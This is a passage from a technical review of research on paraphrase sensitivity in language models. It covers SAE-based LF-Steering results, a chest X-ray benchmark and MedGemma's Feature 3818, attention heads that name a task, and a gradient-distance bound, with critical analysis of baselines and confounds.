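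| Dataset | Unsteered | ActAdd | CAA | SCS | LF-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 46.40 (10.55) | 55.70 (11.63) | 53.90 (9.58) | 57.50 (5.10) | 66.40 (3.39) |
| RobustSST2 | 85.66 (4.88) | 89.44 (4.51) | 86.46 (4.71) | 89.90 (4.54) | 90.13 (3.14) |
| RobustMRPC | 67.15 (5.36) | 49.50 (17.44) | 68.38 (4.77) | 68.62 (4.47) | 68.38 (4.41) |
| PopQA sport | 50.83 (0.79) | 57.31 (0.79) | 53.78 (0.79) | 53.20 (0.80) | 64.43 (0.78) |
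| PopQA capital | 73.33 (0.73) | 73.83 (0.79) | 75.03 (0.81) | 74.36 (0.77) | 75.19 (0.83) |

LF-Steering had the highest accuracy on four datasets. It beat the best competitor by a large margin on two of them, RobustBOOLQ (89 more correct answers out of 1,000) and PopQA sport (about 273 more out of 3,829). The other two margins were tiny. It got two more answers right than SCS out of 872 on RobustSST2, and about seven more than CAA out of 4,515 on PopQA capital. On RobustMRPC, it tied with CAA and got one fewer answer right than SCS.

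On PopQA sport, steering raised accuracy by almost 14 points, but the similarity of the answers fell from 0.79 to 0.78, the lowest value of the five. This is odd for a method meant to improve consistency. Steering can't have made the model repeat one answer to everything, since that would have raised the similarity.

On RobustBOOLQ the gain in consistency looks real. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.7 points at this accuracy, so the reported 3.39 shows no sign of a difference between the instructions. But the researchers also studied t and α on RobustBOOLQ and don't mention choosing the settings on a separate set of questions. Some of the nine-point lead over SCS, which used a fixed α of 5, may therefore come from better tuning.

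To check for side effects, they ran each steered model on 500 items from each of the four unrelated datasets they had used for SCS. LF-Steering correctly classified three more articles on AG News and five more film reviews on IMDB than the unsteered model did. They conclude that it interferes less with other tasks than the alternatives do. The summarization results don't support this, since LF-Steering changed both ROUGE-L scores more than any other method did, from 21.36 to 21.00 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 14.28 to 14.90 on XSum. These changes are small, but a method with little interference should leave the scores where they were.

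### Are the features and the layer responsible?

Yang and colleagues also tried a neuron-level variant, which steers the layer's 4,096 hidden dimensions directly instead of the SAE's features.

| Dataset | Neuron-level | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 50.50 (9.07) | 66.40 (3.39) |
| RobustSST2 | 86.35 (4.78) | 90.13 (3.14) |
| RobustMRPC | 68.13 (4.91) | 68.38 (4.41) |
| PopQA sport | 52.74 (0.79) | 64.43 (0.78) |
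| PopQA capital | 74.36 (0.76) | 75.19 (0.83) |

Steering with features was more accurate than the neuron-level variant on every dataset, but that variant is a weak baseline. If it used the same rule, it added a positive amount to each selected dimension, even though a dimension of the residual stream has no natural positive direction. CAA is a fairer baseline because it keeps the signs of the differences, and it was more accurate than the neuron-level variant on all five datasets.

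Two further controls, both on RobustBOOLQ only, replaced the chosen layer or the chosen features with random ones:

| Condition | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.40% | 10.55 |
| LF-Steering | 66.40% | 3.39 |
| Random layer | 58.40% | 8.01 |
| Random features | 51.10% | 16.59 |

(The paper's own table of controls has 46.50% for the unsteered model, presumably a slip.)

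With a random layer, the method gained 12 of the 20 points and scored slightly higher than SCS, at 58.40% against 57.50%. Choosing the layer with a probe therefore accounts for at most part of the improvement. That part may be smaller than the remaining eight points, since Yang and colleagues don't say how many random layers they tried, and testing only one that happened to work badly could exaggerate the difference.

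The choice of features appears to matter more. Raising random features improved accuracy by less than five points and made it vary much more across instructions. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the two conditions. Only 192 of the 65,536 features (about 0.3%) are active at a time, so a feature drawn at random from the full list would rarely be active, and the rule would rarely raise it. The large standard deviation shows that the random condition did change the model's behaviour, so the researchers may have drawn from a narrower set or dropped the requirement that the feature be active. Without the number of features raised and the size of the resulting shift, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from choosing the right features.

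### Comparison with always giving the commonest answer

Like the SCS results, the LF-Steering results are not broken down by answer, so some of the gains could come from the model giving the most common answer more often. The class balance of the original datasets can be used to check this partially.

*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the standard development sets. MRPC's has 408 sentence pairs, of which 68.4% belong to the larger class, "equivalent". That is 279 pairs, so a model that called every pair equivalent would be right 279 times, or 68.38%. The scores on RobustMRPC, which also has 408 cases, convert to whole answers as follows:

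| Method | Correct out of 408 |
|---|---|
| Always "equivalent" | 279 |
| Unsteered | 274 |
| ActAdd | 202 |
| CAA | 279 |
| SCS | 280 |
| LF-Steering, neuron-level | 278 |
| LF-Steering | 279 |

Four of the five steering methods scored within one answer of the constant strategy, and two matched it exactly. At the least, these four did not do meaningfully better on RobustMRPC than a model that ignores the sentences. Higher scores are possible on this dataset, since fine-tuning reached 80.14% in Yang and colleagues' earlier experiment.

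The steered models could have scored 279 without always answering "equivalent". For example, a model that correctly classified 230 of the 279 equivalent pairs and 49 of the 129 others would get the same score. The unsteered model's score was already within five answers of 279, so a method that changed very little would also end up close to it.

The standard deviations are also inconclusive. The instructions come with different sentence pairs, so even a model that always gave the same answer would typically have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The four methods near 279 have standard deviations between 4.41 and 4.91.

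*GLUE* (2018), the benchmark collection that includes MRPC, reports an F1 score alongside accuracy because the classes are imbalanced. F1 combines the share of "equivalent" answers that are correct with the share of equivalent pairs the model finds. Always answering "equivalent" gets an F1 of 81%, so F1 wouldn't help much here, and it would be more useful to report accuracy on each class separately.

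It is unclear whether RobustMRPC has exactly the same balance as the development set. The rule Yang and colleagues describe would create two cases from any sentence pair on which the instructions led to different answers, and so more than 408 cases in all. But RobustMRPC has 408 cases and RobustSST2 has 872, exactly as many as their development sets. Yang and colleagues either trimmed the result or used one case per item. If they used one case per item, regression to the mean would be less of a concern than their description suggests.

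*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that always answering yes to its yes/no questions scores 62.17% on the development set and 62.31% on the test set. On RobustBOOLQ, the unsteered model, ActAdd, CAA, SCS and LF-Steering with a random layer all score below this, and only full LF-Steering scores above it, by about four points. The 1,000 cases are a sample, so their share of yes answers could differ from 62% by a point or two.

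A short calculation shows how far a shift towards yes could go. Suppose a model ignores the question and answers yes a fraction q of the time. Its expected accuracy is

0.62q + 0.38(1 − q) = 0.38 + 0.24q

This gives 46.4% when q is 0.35 and 57.5% when q is 0.81, so a model with no ability to answer the questions could reproduce the entire SCS gain by saying yes more often. No value of q gives 66.4%, so the model must have used the passages to some extent under LF-Steering. Still, up to 16 of the 20 points gained with LF-Steering could have come from saying yes more often.

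The unsteered model may also have lost points for replies that were not a plain yes or no. Feature 15780 was active on the words that ask for that format, so raising it could have made the model follow the format more often. That would be useful, but it is different from making the model treat paraphrases alike. Counting yes, no and other replies before and after steering would distinguish these explanations.

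This problem doesn't arise on RobustSST2, since the larger class makes up only 50.9% of the development set.

### How well SAE steering works in general

Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are good tools for steering. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, which tests whether a steered model can follow an instruction fluently while including a given concept in its text. SAE steering did worse than several simple alternatives, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

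In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that much of this poor result came from how features were labelled and chosen. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, but trailed prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in production. Their result is consistent with the large gap between selected and random features in LF-Steering. It also suggests that using a single α for all features, as LF-Steering does, may be a poor choice.

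A feature's effect can vary with the context. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered single features in four models and compared each feature's effect on the output scores in one context with its average effect. On this measure, 1 means that a feature's effects always lie along the same line. Features that Duan had predicted would behave well averaged 0.61 in GPT-2-small but only 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B. The contexts were varied Wikipedia passages. Two wordings of one question are much more alike, so effects may vary less across paraphrases.

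Duan could partly predict the side effects of steering a feature from properties measured beforehand. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering features predicted to have fewer side effects disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to the size of the steering effect, than steering those predicted to have more. The best predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

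LF-Steering raises many features at once, which may have effects that tests of single features miss. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified three features of Gemma-2-2B, each related to how the model talks about itself, and then asked for unrelated text such as a soup recipe. When they raised all three together, 58.3% of the outputs broke down into repetition or similar failures, compared with none when they raised one of the features at the same setting. Random directions of the same total size caused such failures in only 1.7% of outputs, so the size of the change does not explain the failures. A similar control would have made the random-feature comparison in LF-Steering easier to interpret.

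The same experiments give a reason to be careful with labels like "looking for answer", which Yang and colleagues inferred from the prompts that activate a feature. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was active when the model disclaimed having feelings, which suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". But amplifying it reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, and to zero at twice the strength, as the model's tone became contemplative and philosophical.

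At the lower of those two strengths, the usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the replies. But their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal, and only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. LF-Steering's tests could easily miss damage like this, because most of the answers are a single word or a short phrase and the summaries are scored only on word overlap.

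## A phrasing-sensitive feature in a chest X-ray model

SCS and LF-Steering change many components at once, so it is hard to tell what any one of them does. Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of one model's inconsistency to a single SAE feature, then removed that feature while the model ran. They used MedGemma-4B, a vision-language model from Google with four billion parameters, and gave it chest X-rays with questions about them.

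### Flip rates on PSF-Med

Sadanandan and Behzadan built a benchmark called PSF-Med (PSF stands for paraphrase sensitivity failure). The version they used to study MedGemma's internals has 19,748 questions about 5,534 X-rays, with about 92,000 paraphrases. The X-rays come from a hospital in Boston (the MIMIC-CXR dataset) and one in Spain (PadChest). A larger version, with 26,850 questions and 92,856 checked paraphrases, tests nine vision-language models.

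GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The researchers kept those that a model trained on clinical text placed close to the original question, and dropped pairs with opposite meanings, such as "Is there X?" and "Is X absent?" They set the cut-off for closeness after two annotators reviewed 100 pairs. Their research group, SAIL Lab, now keeps a public leaderboard that uses paraphrases screened by GPT-5-mini. The lab reports that clinicians audited 1,200 pairs.

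The flip rates below are per question.

| Model | PadChest (Spain) | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| CheXagent | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 15.6% |
| RadFM | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2% | 35.9% |

The models mostly flip on different questions. The average correlation between two models' flips was 0.07, so a repair that works for one may do little for another.

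These rates depend heavily on how the researchers select questions and read the answers. For MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, the benchmark paper also gives 4.8% per pair of wordings, while the leaderboard gives 8.3%. In their companion paper on fine-tuning the model, Sadanandan and Behzadan put the rate per pair on PSF-Med at 0.16%. LLaVA-Rad's rate on PadChest varies even more, from 58.2% to the leaderboard's 0.8% per pair, which comes with a warning that the model said yes to more than 98% of the original questions.

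*Knowing or Guessing?*, by an independent group (Jiang, Chen and colleagues), also found that medical vision-language models are fragile when a question is reworded. Newer general-purpose models still have the problem. In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested several on the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets. Kimi K3 changed its answer on 5.7% of paraphrase pairs, Claude Opus 5 on 8.4% (9.5% with thinking switched on) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate was also low, at 5.9%, but it may have had an advantage because it had also judged which paraphrases were equivalent.

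### Blank and swapped images

A model that ignores the X-ray can be very consistent. If it answers "Is there cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart) from how common the condition is, the wording will matter less and the patient won't matter at all. Sadanandan and Behzadan used two tests to look for this. They replaced the X-ray with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same, which they call text-only agreement. They also swapped in another patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed, which they call swap sensitivity. The results are for 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present:

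| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B had the fewest flips but also depended least on the image. It was still the most accurate of the three on questions with verified answers (74.8%, against 71.2% for MedGemma-4B). Its guesses from the text alone presumably match how common each finding is, so accuracy wouldn't reveal its weak dependence on the image either.

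The researchers see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but three models are weak evidence for one. CheXagent doesn't fit this pattern, since it changed its answers more often than MedGemma-4B and depended less on the image.

The levels in the table are also hard to judge in isolation. A perfect model that answers no whenever the image is blank will give the same answer with and without the X-ray on every question whose correct answer is no. If 70% of the correct answers are no, its text-only agreement is 70%. If 20% of patients have the finding, two patients picked at random differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, so swapping images changes the perfect model's answer only 32% of the time. A model that uses the image well could therefore have MedGemma-4B's figures of 66.4% and 30.8%. Comparing models on the same questions is safer.

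A follow-up study, *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), checked both properties together for each question. It looked for questions that a model answered the same way in every wording and again without the X-ray. LLaVA-Rad did this on 721 of 732 PadChest questions (98.5%). The model was right 82.6% of the time, but about 81% of the correct answers in that dataset were "yes".

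Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the share of such questions correlated at −0.89 with the flip rate. This is partly because only questions without a flip can count towards the share, so it has to be small when the flip rate is high. The LLaVA-Rad result doesn't depend on the correlation, and it is a good reason to run the model without the image before trusting a low flip rate.

### Finding Feature 3818

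To see what changes inside MedGemma-4B when rewording a question flips its answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear cases from MIMIC-CXR. In each, both replies were unambiguous and the two wordings were more similar than the benchmark normally requires. The answer went from yes to no in 94 cases and from no to yes in 64.

They used a ready-made SAE from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection. The SAE has 16,384 features, about 77 of them active at a time. Google trained it on a general-purpose Gemma model rather than on MedGemma. The benchmark paper calls that model Gemma 2, probably by mistake, since *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes an SAE from the same collection as trained for Gemma 3. The SAE still seems to work on MedGemma. In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that its reconstructions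 kept 99.7% of the variance in the original activations, on both medical and general text.

For each case, they ran the model on both wordings and recorded the residual stream at the last token after layer 17, the middle of the model's 34 layers. They passed both activations through the SAE and subtracted one list of features from the other:

Δf = f(paraphrase) − f(original)

Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that changed most. The pair of questions about fluid around the lung, mentioned at the start of this reference, is their main example:

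| | "Is there pleural effusion?" | "Is pleural fluid present?" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 3818 | 0 | 268 |
| Margin (yes minus no) | 8.75 | −0.625 |
| Answer | yes | no |

Over the 158 cases, the change in Feature 3818 correlated with the change in the margin (r = 0.71). The feature could still have been a by-product of whatever caused the flips, so the researchers tested this with patching.

### Undoing the change in one feature

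Ordinary activation patching would copy the whole activation from one run into the other. Here the researchers reversed only the change in Feature 3818. If x is the paraphrase's activation and d is the feature's direction, then

x_patched = x − Δf₃₈₁₈ · d

In the pleural effusion case, the patch subtracted 268 times the feature's direction. This raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0 and changed the answer back to yes. The margins for the two wordings had differed by 9.375 (8.75 versus −0.625), so the patch recovered 28% of the difference (2.625).

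The restored answer is less impressive than it sounds, because the paraphrase's margin was so close to zero that recovering 7% of the gap was enough to change the answer. As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan patched ten random features that had barely changed between the wordings. These recovered 8% on average, also just enough to change the answer.

It is also unclear why that control would move the margin by an average of 0.75, since the formula subtracts almost nothing if a feature has barely changed. A random direction of the same length as the real change would have been a better comparison.

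The results over all 158 cases, which only the benchmark paper reports, are more convincing:

| Result of patching Feature 3818 | |
|---|---|
| Mean share of the margin recovered | 44.8% (95% interval 40.1% to 49.5%) |
| Median share recovered | 41.2% |
| Cases with more than half recovered | 62 of 158 |
| Cases in which the original answer returned | 23 of 158 |

So the feature affects many flips, but patching it is seldom enough to undo one. In at least 39 cases, the patch recovered more than half of the gap, but the model still didn't return to its first answer. That can only happen if the model favoured the second answer by a larger margin than it had favoured the first.

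Recovery depended on how much the feature had changed. In the 43 cases with less than a quarter recovered, the feature changed by 82 units on average, compared with 241 in the cases with high recovery. Some other part of the model must cause most of the shift in those 43 cases.

The researchers also patched 158 pairs that had not flipped, and the margin moved by only 0.03 on average. They take this to mean that the patch acts specifically on flips. But the patch probably had almost nothing to subtract, since Feature 3818 changed in only 3 of 30 such pairs in the companion paper. It is still useful to know that the feature usually stays steady when the answer doesn't change.

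### Clamping the feature

Patching can't serve as a repair, because it requires a second wording to compare with. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore clamped Feature 3818 to zero on every input:

x_clamped = x − f₃₈₁₈ · d

For the pleural effusion pair, this should give the same result as the patch, provided the clamp acts only on the last token. The feature was already zero for the original wording, so its margin stays at 8.75, while the paraphrase's margin rises to 2.0. Both answers are then yes, although the margins still differ by 6.75.

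They compared clamping with a simpler fix that doesn't change the activations. It looks up the finding a question mentions and rewrites the question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The table gives results for 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
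| Clamp Feature 3818 | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Rewrite into template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |

Clamping reduced the number of questions with a flip by about 210, but it also reduced the number of correct answers by about 57 and added 2% to the running time. When the researchers clamped a different feature that was about equally active but unrelated to flips, the flip rate hardly changed (15.4%), so the reduction depends on which feature is clamped.

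On PadChest, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8% with clamping, to 35.2% with the template, and to 30.5% with both. Clamping still left about a third of the questions with contradictory answers, and it lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 67.6%. Sadanandan and Behzadan had found the feature using only MIMIC-CXR cases, so PadChest is a fair test on new data.

It is unclear exactly which questions the MIMIC-CXR results cover. By the paper's breakdown, only 3,248 questions in that dataset are about whether a finding is present, how severe it is, or which view the X-ray shows. The rest are about what is abnormal or where, and don't have yes/no answers.

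### Why the template leaves any flips

If the lookup recognised the finding in every wording of a question, all the wordings would become the same prompt. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so identical prompts would get identical answers and the flip rate would be zero. The remaining 12.4% flip rate must come from wordings that the lookup missed or matched to the wrong finding.

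The template's dictionary covers 14 findings and their common synonyms, while the 158 flip cases alone involve 23. It left 12% of questions unchanged. A larger dictionary, or a language model that rewrites the questions, could probably remove far more flips. Clamping's lead over the template (10.8% against 12.4%) is therefore partly due to a weak lookup, and does not show that changing activations works better than changing the prompt.

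Templates also have drawbacks. This one discards any detail about size, side or certainty, so "Is there a large effusion on the left?" would become a question about any effusion. It makes the model's accuracy depend on a single wording, which may not be the best one, and it is of little use for questions that don't fit a known form. Clamping avoids these problems because the model still receives the user's question.

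### Consistent, or just more likely to say yes?

Feature 3818 pushed the margin towards no in the pleural effusion case, and Sadanandan and Behzadan believe that it generally makes the model less likely to report a finding. If so, setting it to zero should produce more yes answers, and some flips would disappear simply because both margins had moved above zero, as in the invented example at the start of this reference. They acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in false positives and false negatives. This is a serious gap for a diagnostic tool, because a 1.3-point loss in accuracy could hide a larger rise in false positives, offset by fewer false negatives.

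The image tests at least rule out a complete collapse into always answering yes. A model that did so would give the same answer to every blank image and never change its answer when an image was swapped. With the clamp, agreement on blank images fell by 3.3 points and sensitivity to swaps rose by 1.6. The researchers conclude that the clamped model relies more on the image.

A small shift towards yes could also explain the rise in swap sensitivity. If a model says yes on the same share q of X-rays for every question, two random X-rays get different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 30.8% when q is 19.0% and 32.4% when q is 20.3%. In this simple case, saying yes about one percentage point more often would be enough to produce the rise.

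### What the feature responds to

In the benchmark paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret Feature 3818 as a detector of formal clinical language. On this account, formal questions make the model conservative, and casual ones make it more likely to say yes. In the companion paper, they suggest that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about whether it can be excluded. They write that this is not a simple contrast between formal and casual language.

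The measurements in the two papers are difficult to reconcile:

| Question | Feature 3818 | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 | Benchmark |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 | Benchmark |
| "Does this show X?" | 0 to 50 | Benchmark |
| "Does this show pneumothorax?" | 296 | Companion |
| "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" | 0 | Companion |
| "Is there evidence of mass?" | 0 | Companion |
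| "Can you see a tumor?" | 140 | Companion |

"Does this show" barely activates the feature in one paper and strongly activates it in the other. In the last two rows, the formal question leaves the feature at zero and the casual one activates it, which is the reverse of the benchmark paper's account. The feature's value may well also depend on the image or the finding, since the last token can attend to both. The test comparing questions about presence with questions about exclusion used one X-ray and four questions of each type.

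Neither interpretation explains the pleural effusion pair. "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" are both non-casual questions about presence, yet the feature went from 0 to 268. The contrast between presence and exclusion also can't explain the benchmark's flips in general, because the researchers had removed the pairs that mix the two.

Some evidence supports the idea that formality matters. Clamping reduced flips by 35% (from 18.7% to 12.1%) on paraphrases that changed the formality, but by 19% (from 7.2% to 5.8%) on those that just swapped in a synonym. The largest reduction, 38%, was for a group that the paper labels "negation-adjacent", which includes changes as mild as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?"

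These rates warrant some caution. The negation-adjacent group makes up 18% of all paraphrases and had a flip rate of 28.4% before clamping. If MIMIC-CXR has the same mix of paraphrases, that group alone would account for flips on 5.1% of all pairs, more than the 4.8% the paper reports for all groups.

The dispute over the feature's label doesn't affect the drop in flips, because clamping doesn't require a correct label. But without knowing what the feature responds to, nobody can predict which questions the clamp will change, or whether it removes something the model needs in cases the benchmark doesn't cover.

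### One feature among several

Clamping any one of the five features that changed most across the 158 cases reduced the flip rate by 18% to 31%, with Feature 3818 giving the largest reduction. The paper doesn't report the result of clamping all five together, which would show whether their effects are separate or whether they all represent the same difference.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested features chosen by how well they predicted flips, similar to how methods like SCS choose components by how well they predict inconsistency. They clamped the five best predictors, excluding feature 3818, all at once, and the flip rate fell only from 15.6% to 14.1%. Each of the features chosen for their change between wordings had a larger effect when clamped alone. In this model, at least, how well a feature predicted flips was a poor guide to whether it caused them.

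The researchers also chose the layer. The benchmark paper justifies layer 17 by reporting that feature 3818 was most active and best predicted flips there. But each layer normally has its own SAE with its own numbering, so feature 3818 at layer 10 would have no connection to feature 3818 at layer 17. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched features across layers. When they later fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, training its early layers worked better than training the layers around 17.

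Sadanandan and Behzadan expect that a newly trained SAE would number its features differently but still contain one with the same role. Recent evidence makes this uncertain. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, even though these SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well. Another SAE for MedGemma could therefore be just as accurate but split the role of Feature 3818 among several features, none of which would have the same effect when clamped.

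## Attention heads that name the task, and why some prompts fail

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for what changes inside MedGemma-4B when the wording changes. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SCS) instead looked for what different wordings have in common, in a 2026 study of antonym and capital-city prompts. They found attention heads whose output, read as words, describes the task. Very different prompts for the same task activate many of the same heads, and prompts that fail tend to activate them less.

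The study covers 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the company that makes a product. The researchers presented each task either with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with worked examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Reading a head's output as words

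A head adds its output u to the residual stream, so we can also apply the matrix W that turns the final stream into logits to u alone. The largest entries of Wu correspond to the tokens the head promotes most. This technique is called the logit lens.

| Layer and head | Prompt | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 25 | "The capital city of Japan is" | cities, towns |
| 16, 25 | "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | cities, towns |
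| 16, 25 | "The company that produces Mini E is" | companies, firms |
| 13, 22 | "The antonym of push is" | opposite, reverse |
| 13, 22 | "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" | multiple |

Yang and colleagues wrote a list of descriptive words for each task. They call a head a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list. A head qualifies for a style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style, which is a lenient standard. The choice of words seems to matter little, because lists written by three language models led to similar heads. Unlike the search in SCS, this one needs neither a probe nor a record of which prompts agree.

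When the prompt includes an instruction, a head might simply copy "city" from it. The worked examples don't contain the word, but "cities" could describe London and Seoul rather than the task. The antonym task is better evidence because, after pairs like "narrow: wide" and "avoid: confront", head 22 in layer 13 still promotes "reverse" and "opposite", which describe the relation between the words rather than the words themselves.

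### Instructions and examples share many heads

Among prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for both styles. Their outputs were also interchangeable to some degree. In the "Japan:" experiment described earlier, patching in scaled-up averages from instructions or from examples had similar effects. The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so on some tasks other parts of the model must carry most of the information about what to do.

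Function vectors are a likely candidate. They summarise the outputs of attention heads and can make a model perform a task when added to a bare prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) found that function vectors from instructions and from examples depend on components that only partly overlap. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. It also found that the heads that represented a concept most stably across formats were mostly different from the heads that drove performance.

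Yang and colleagues found little overlap between lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads. A model may therefore represent the task stably but still depend partly on other heads that vary with the format.

### Weak signals and competing tasks

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than failing prompts did, and the heads' outputs were larger (measured by vector length). Adding more worked examples to a prompt also increased the number of active heads and the size of their outputs, and one or the other correlated positively with accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks. This correlation is weak evidence that the heads improve accuracy, because anything else that grows with the number of examples would also correlate with accuracy.

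The researchers propose that lexical task heads guide another set of heads, called retrieval heads, whose outputs promote the answer itself ("Tokyo"). If the task signal is too weak, the model may answer by loose association. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gives the film's title instead of Dodge.

A prompt can also activate the heads for another task. One of the paper's prompts reads "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended answer is again Dodge, but Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country. The model answered "America". Prompts with the missile example activated fewer heads for the producer task than prompts with clear examples did, and activated them less strongly. They also activated the heads for the country task more strongly.

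The same thing happened in a task where the model had to pick the even number from each pair. It was right 94% of the time after examples that fit only that rule, and 0% of the time after examples in which the even number also came first.

But picking the first number is a reasonable reading of those examples. The two prompts specify different things, so they are not paraphrases in the sense used for flip rates. The experiment shows that ambiguity can shift activity from one task's heads to another's. It doesn't test whether two equally clear wordings of a question do the same.

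### Does strengthening the heads repair a prompt?

Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with their average over successful prompts. Scaling up this average fixed some of the failures. It also made more retrieval heads promote the right answer and raised the logits they gave it, as expected under the proposed mechanism.

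Results on a set of prompts that all fail can only improve, so a fuller test would apply the same change to prompts that already work and count how many it breaks. The repair also doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the failure, because a strong enough reminder of the task might overcome an error with another cause. A more direct test would weaken the heads in a successful prompt until their output matched that of a failing one, and see whether the model then fails.

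The strength of the change matters here too. In a test on 164 coding problems, the researchers boosted heads associated with Python while the model was completing JavaScript. A small boost did nothing, a moderate one produced Python 90% of the time, and a large one made the model repeat the word "Python". Even the moderate boost was imperfect, since in the paper's example the Python code appears as comments inside an otherwise empty JavaScript function.

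On three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, boosting the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance. The researchers note that their account is partial and may not extend to tasks that can't be described in a few words.

### A bound from gradients and distances

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu study how much the probability of an answer can change when the hidden state changes, rather than looking for particular components.

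Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings at some layer, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. The gradient g lists how fast the log-probability of the correct answer changes as each number in h₀ changes. If the two states are close, the change in log-probability is approximately

Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. So, to the same approximation,

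|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Suppose g = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If Δh = (3, 4), with length 5, the log-probability changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which equals the bound. If Δh = (4, −3), the length is still 5 and the bound is still 2.5, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A small bound therefore guarantees a steady answer, but when the bound is large the answer may or may not be steady.

Liu and Chu computed the bound for 11 small models, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, and the bound tended to rise through the layers in every model. They compare this with an image classifier, which moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers, and conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart.

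I would put less weight on that contrast than they do.

For the image classifier, they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do this for the language models. Residual stream vectors in these models usually get longer as each layer adds to them, which may explain part of the growth in distance.

The bound's rise with depth doesn't show that sensitivity is building up. For a given pair of prompts, the change in log-probability is a single number, and the calculation at each layer bounds that same number, so a higher bound is just a looser one. A distance of 70 may also be too large for the linear approximation, which the paper acknowledges can introduce errors.

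Several of the 12 templates end with the answer options, while others end with "Answer:". When a prompt ends with the options, the model may well start a new line or a sentence before giving a letter, which lowers the probability of all four letters. The log-probability of the correct letter then falls, even if the margin between it and the others, and so the model's choice, stays the same.

The bound tracked an existing measure of how often rewording changes whether an answer is correct, but only within model families, each of which had two or three members. The swapping experiment described earlier, in which replacing one wording's hidden state with the other's narrowed the gap, is better evidence that the difference between the states matters. But it can't show whether the distance between the states or the direction of their difference is responsible, because a swap removes both.

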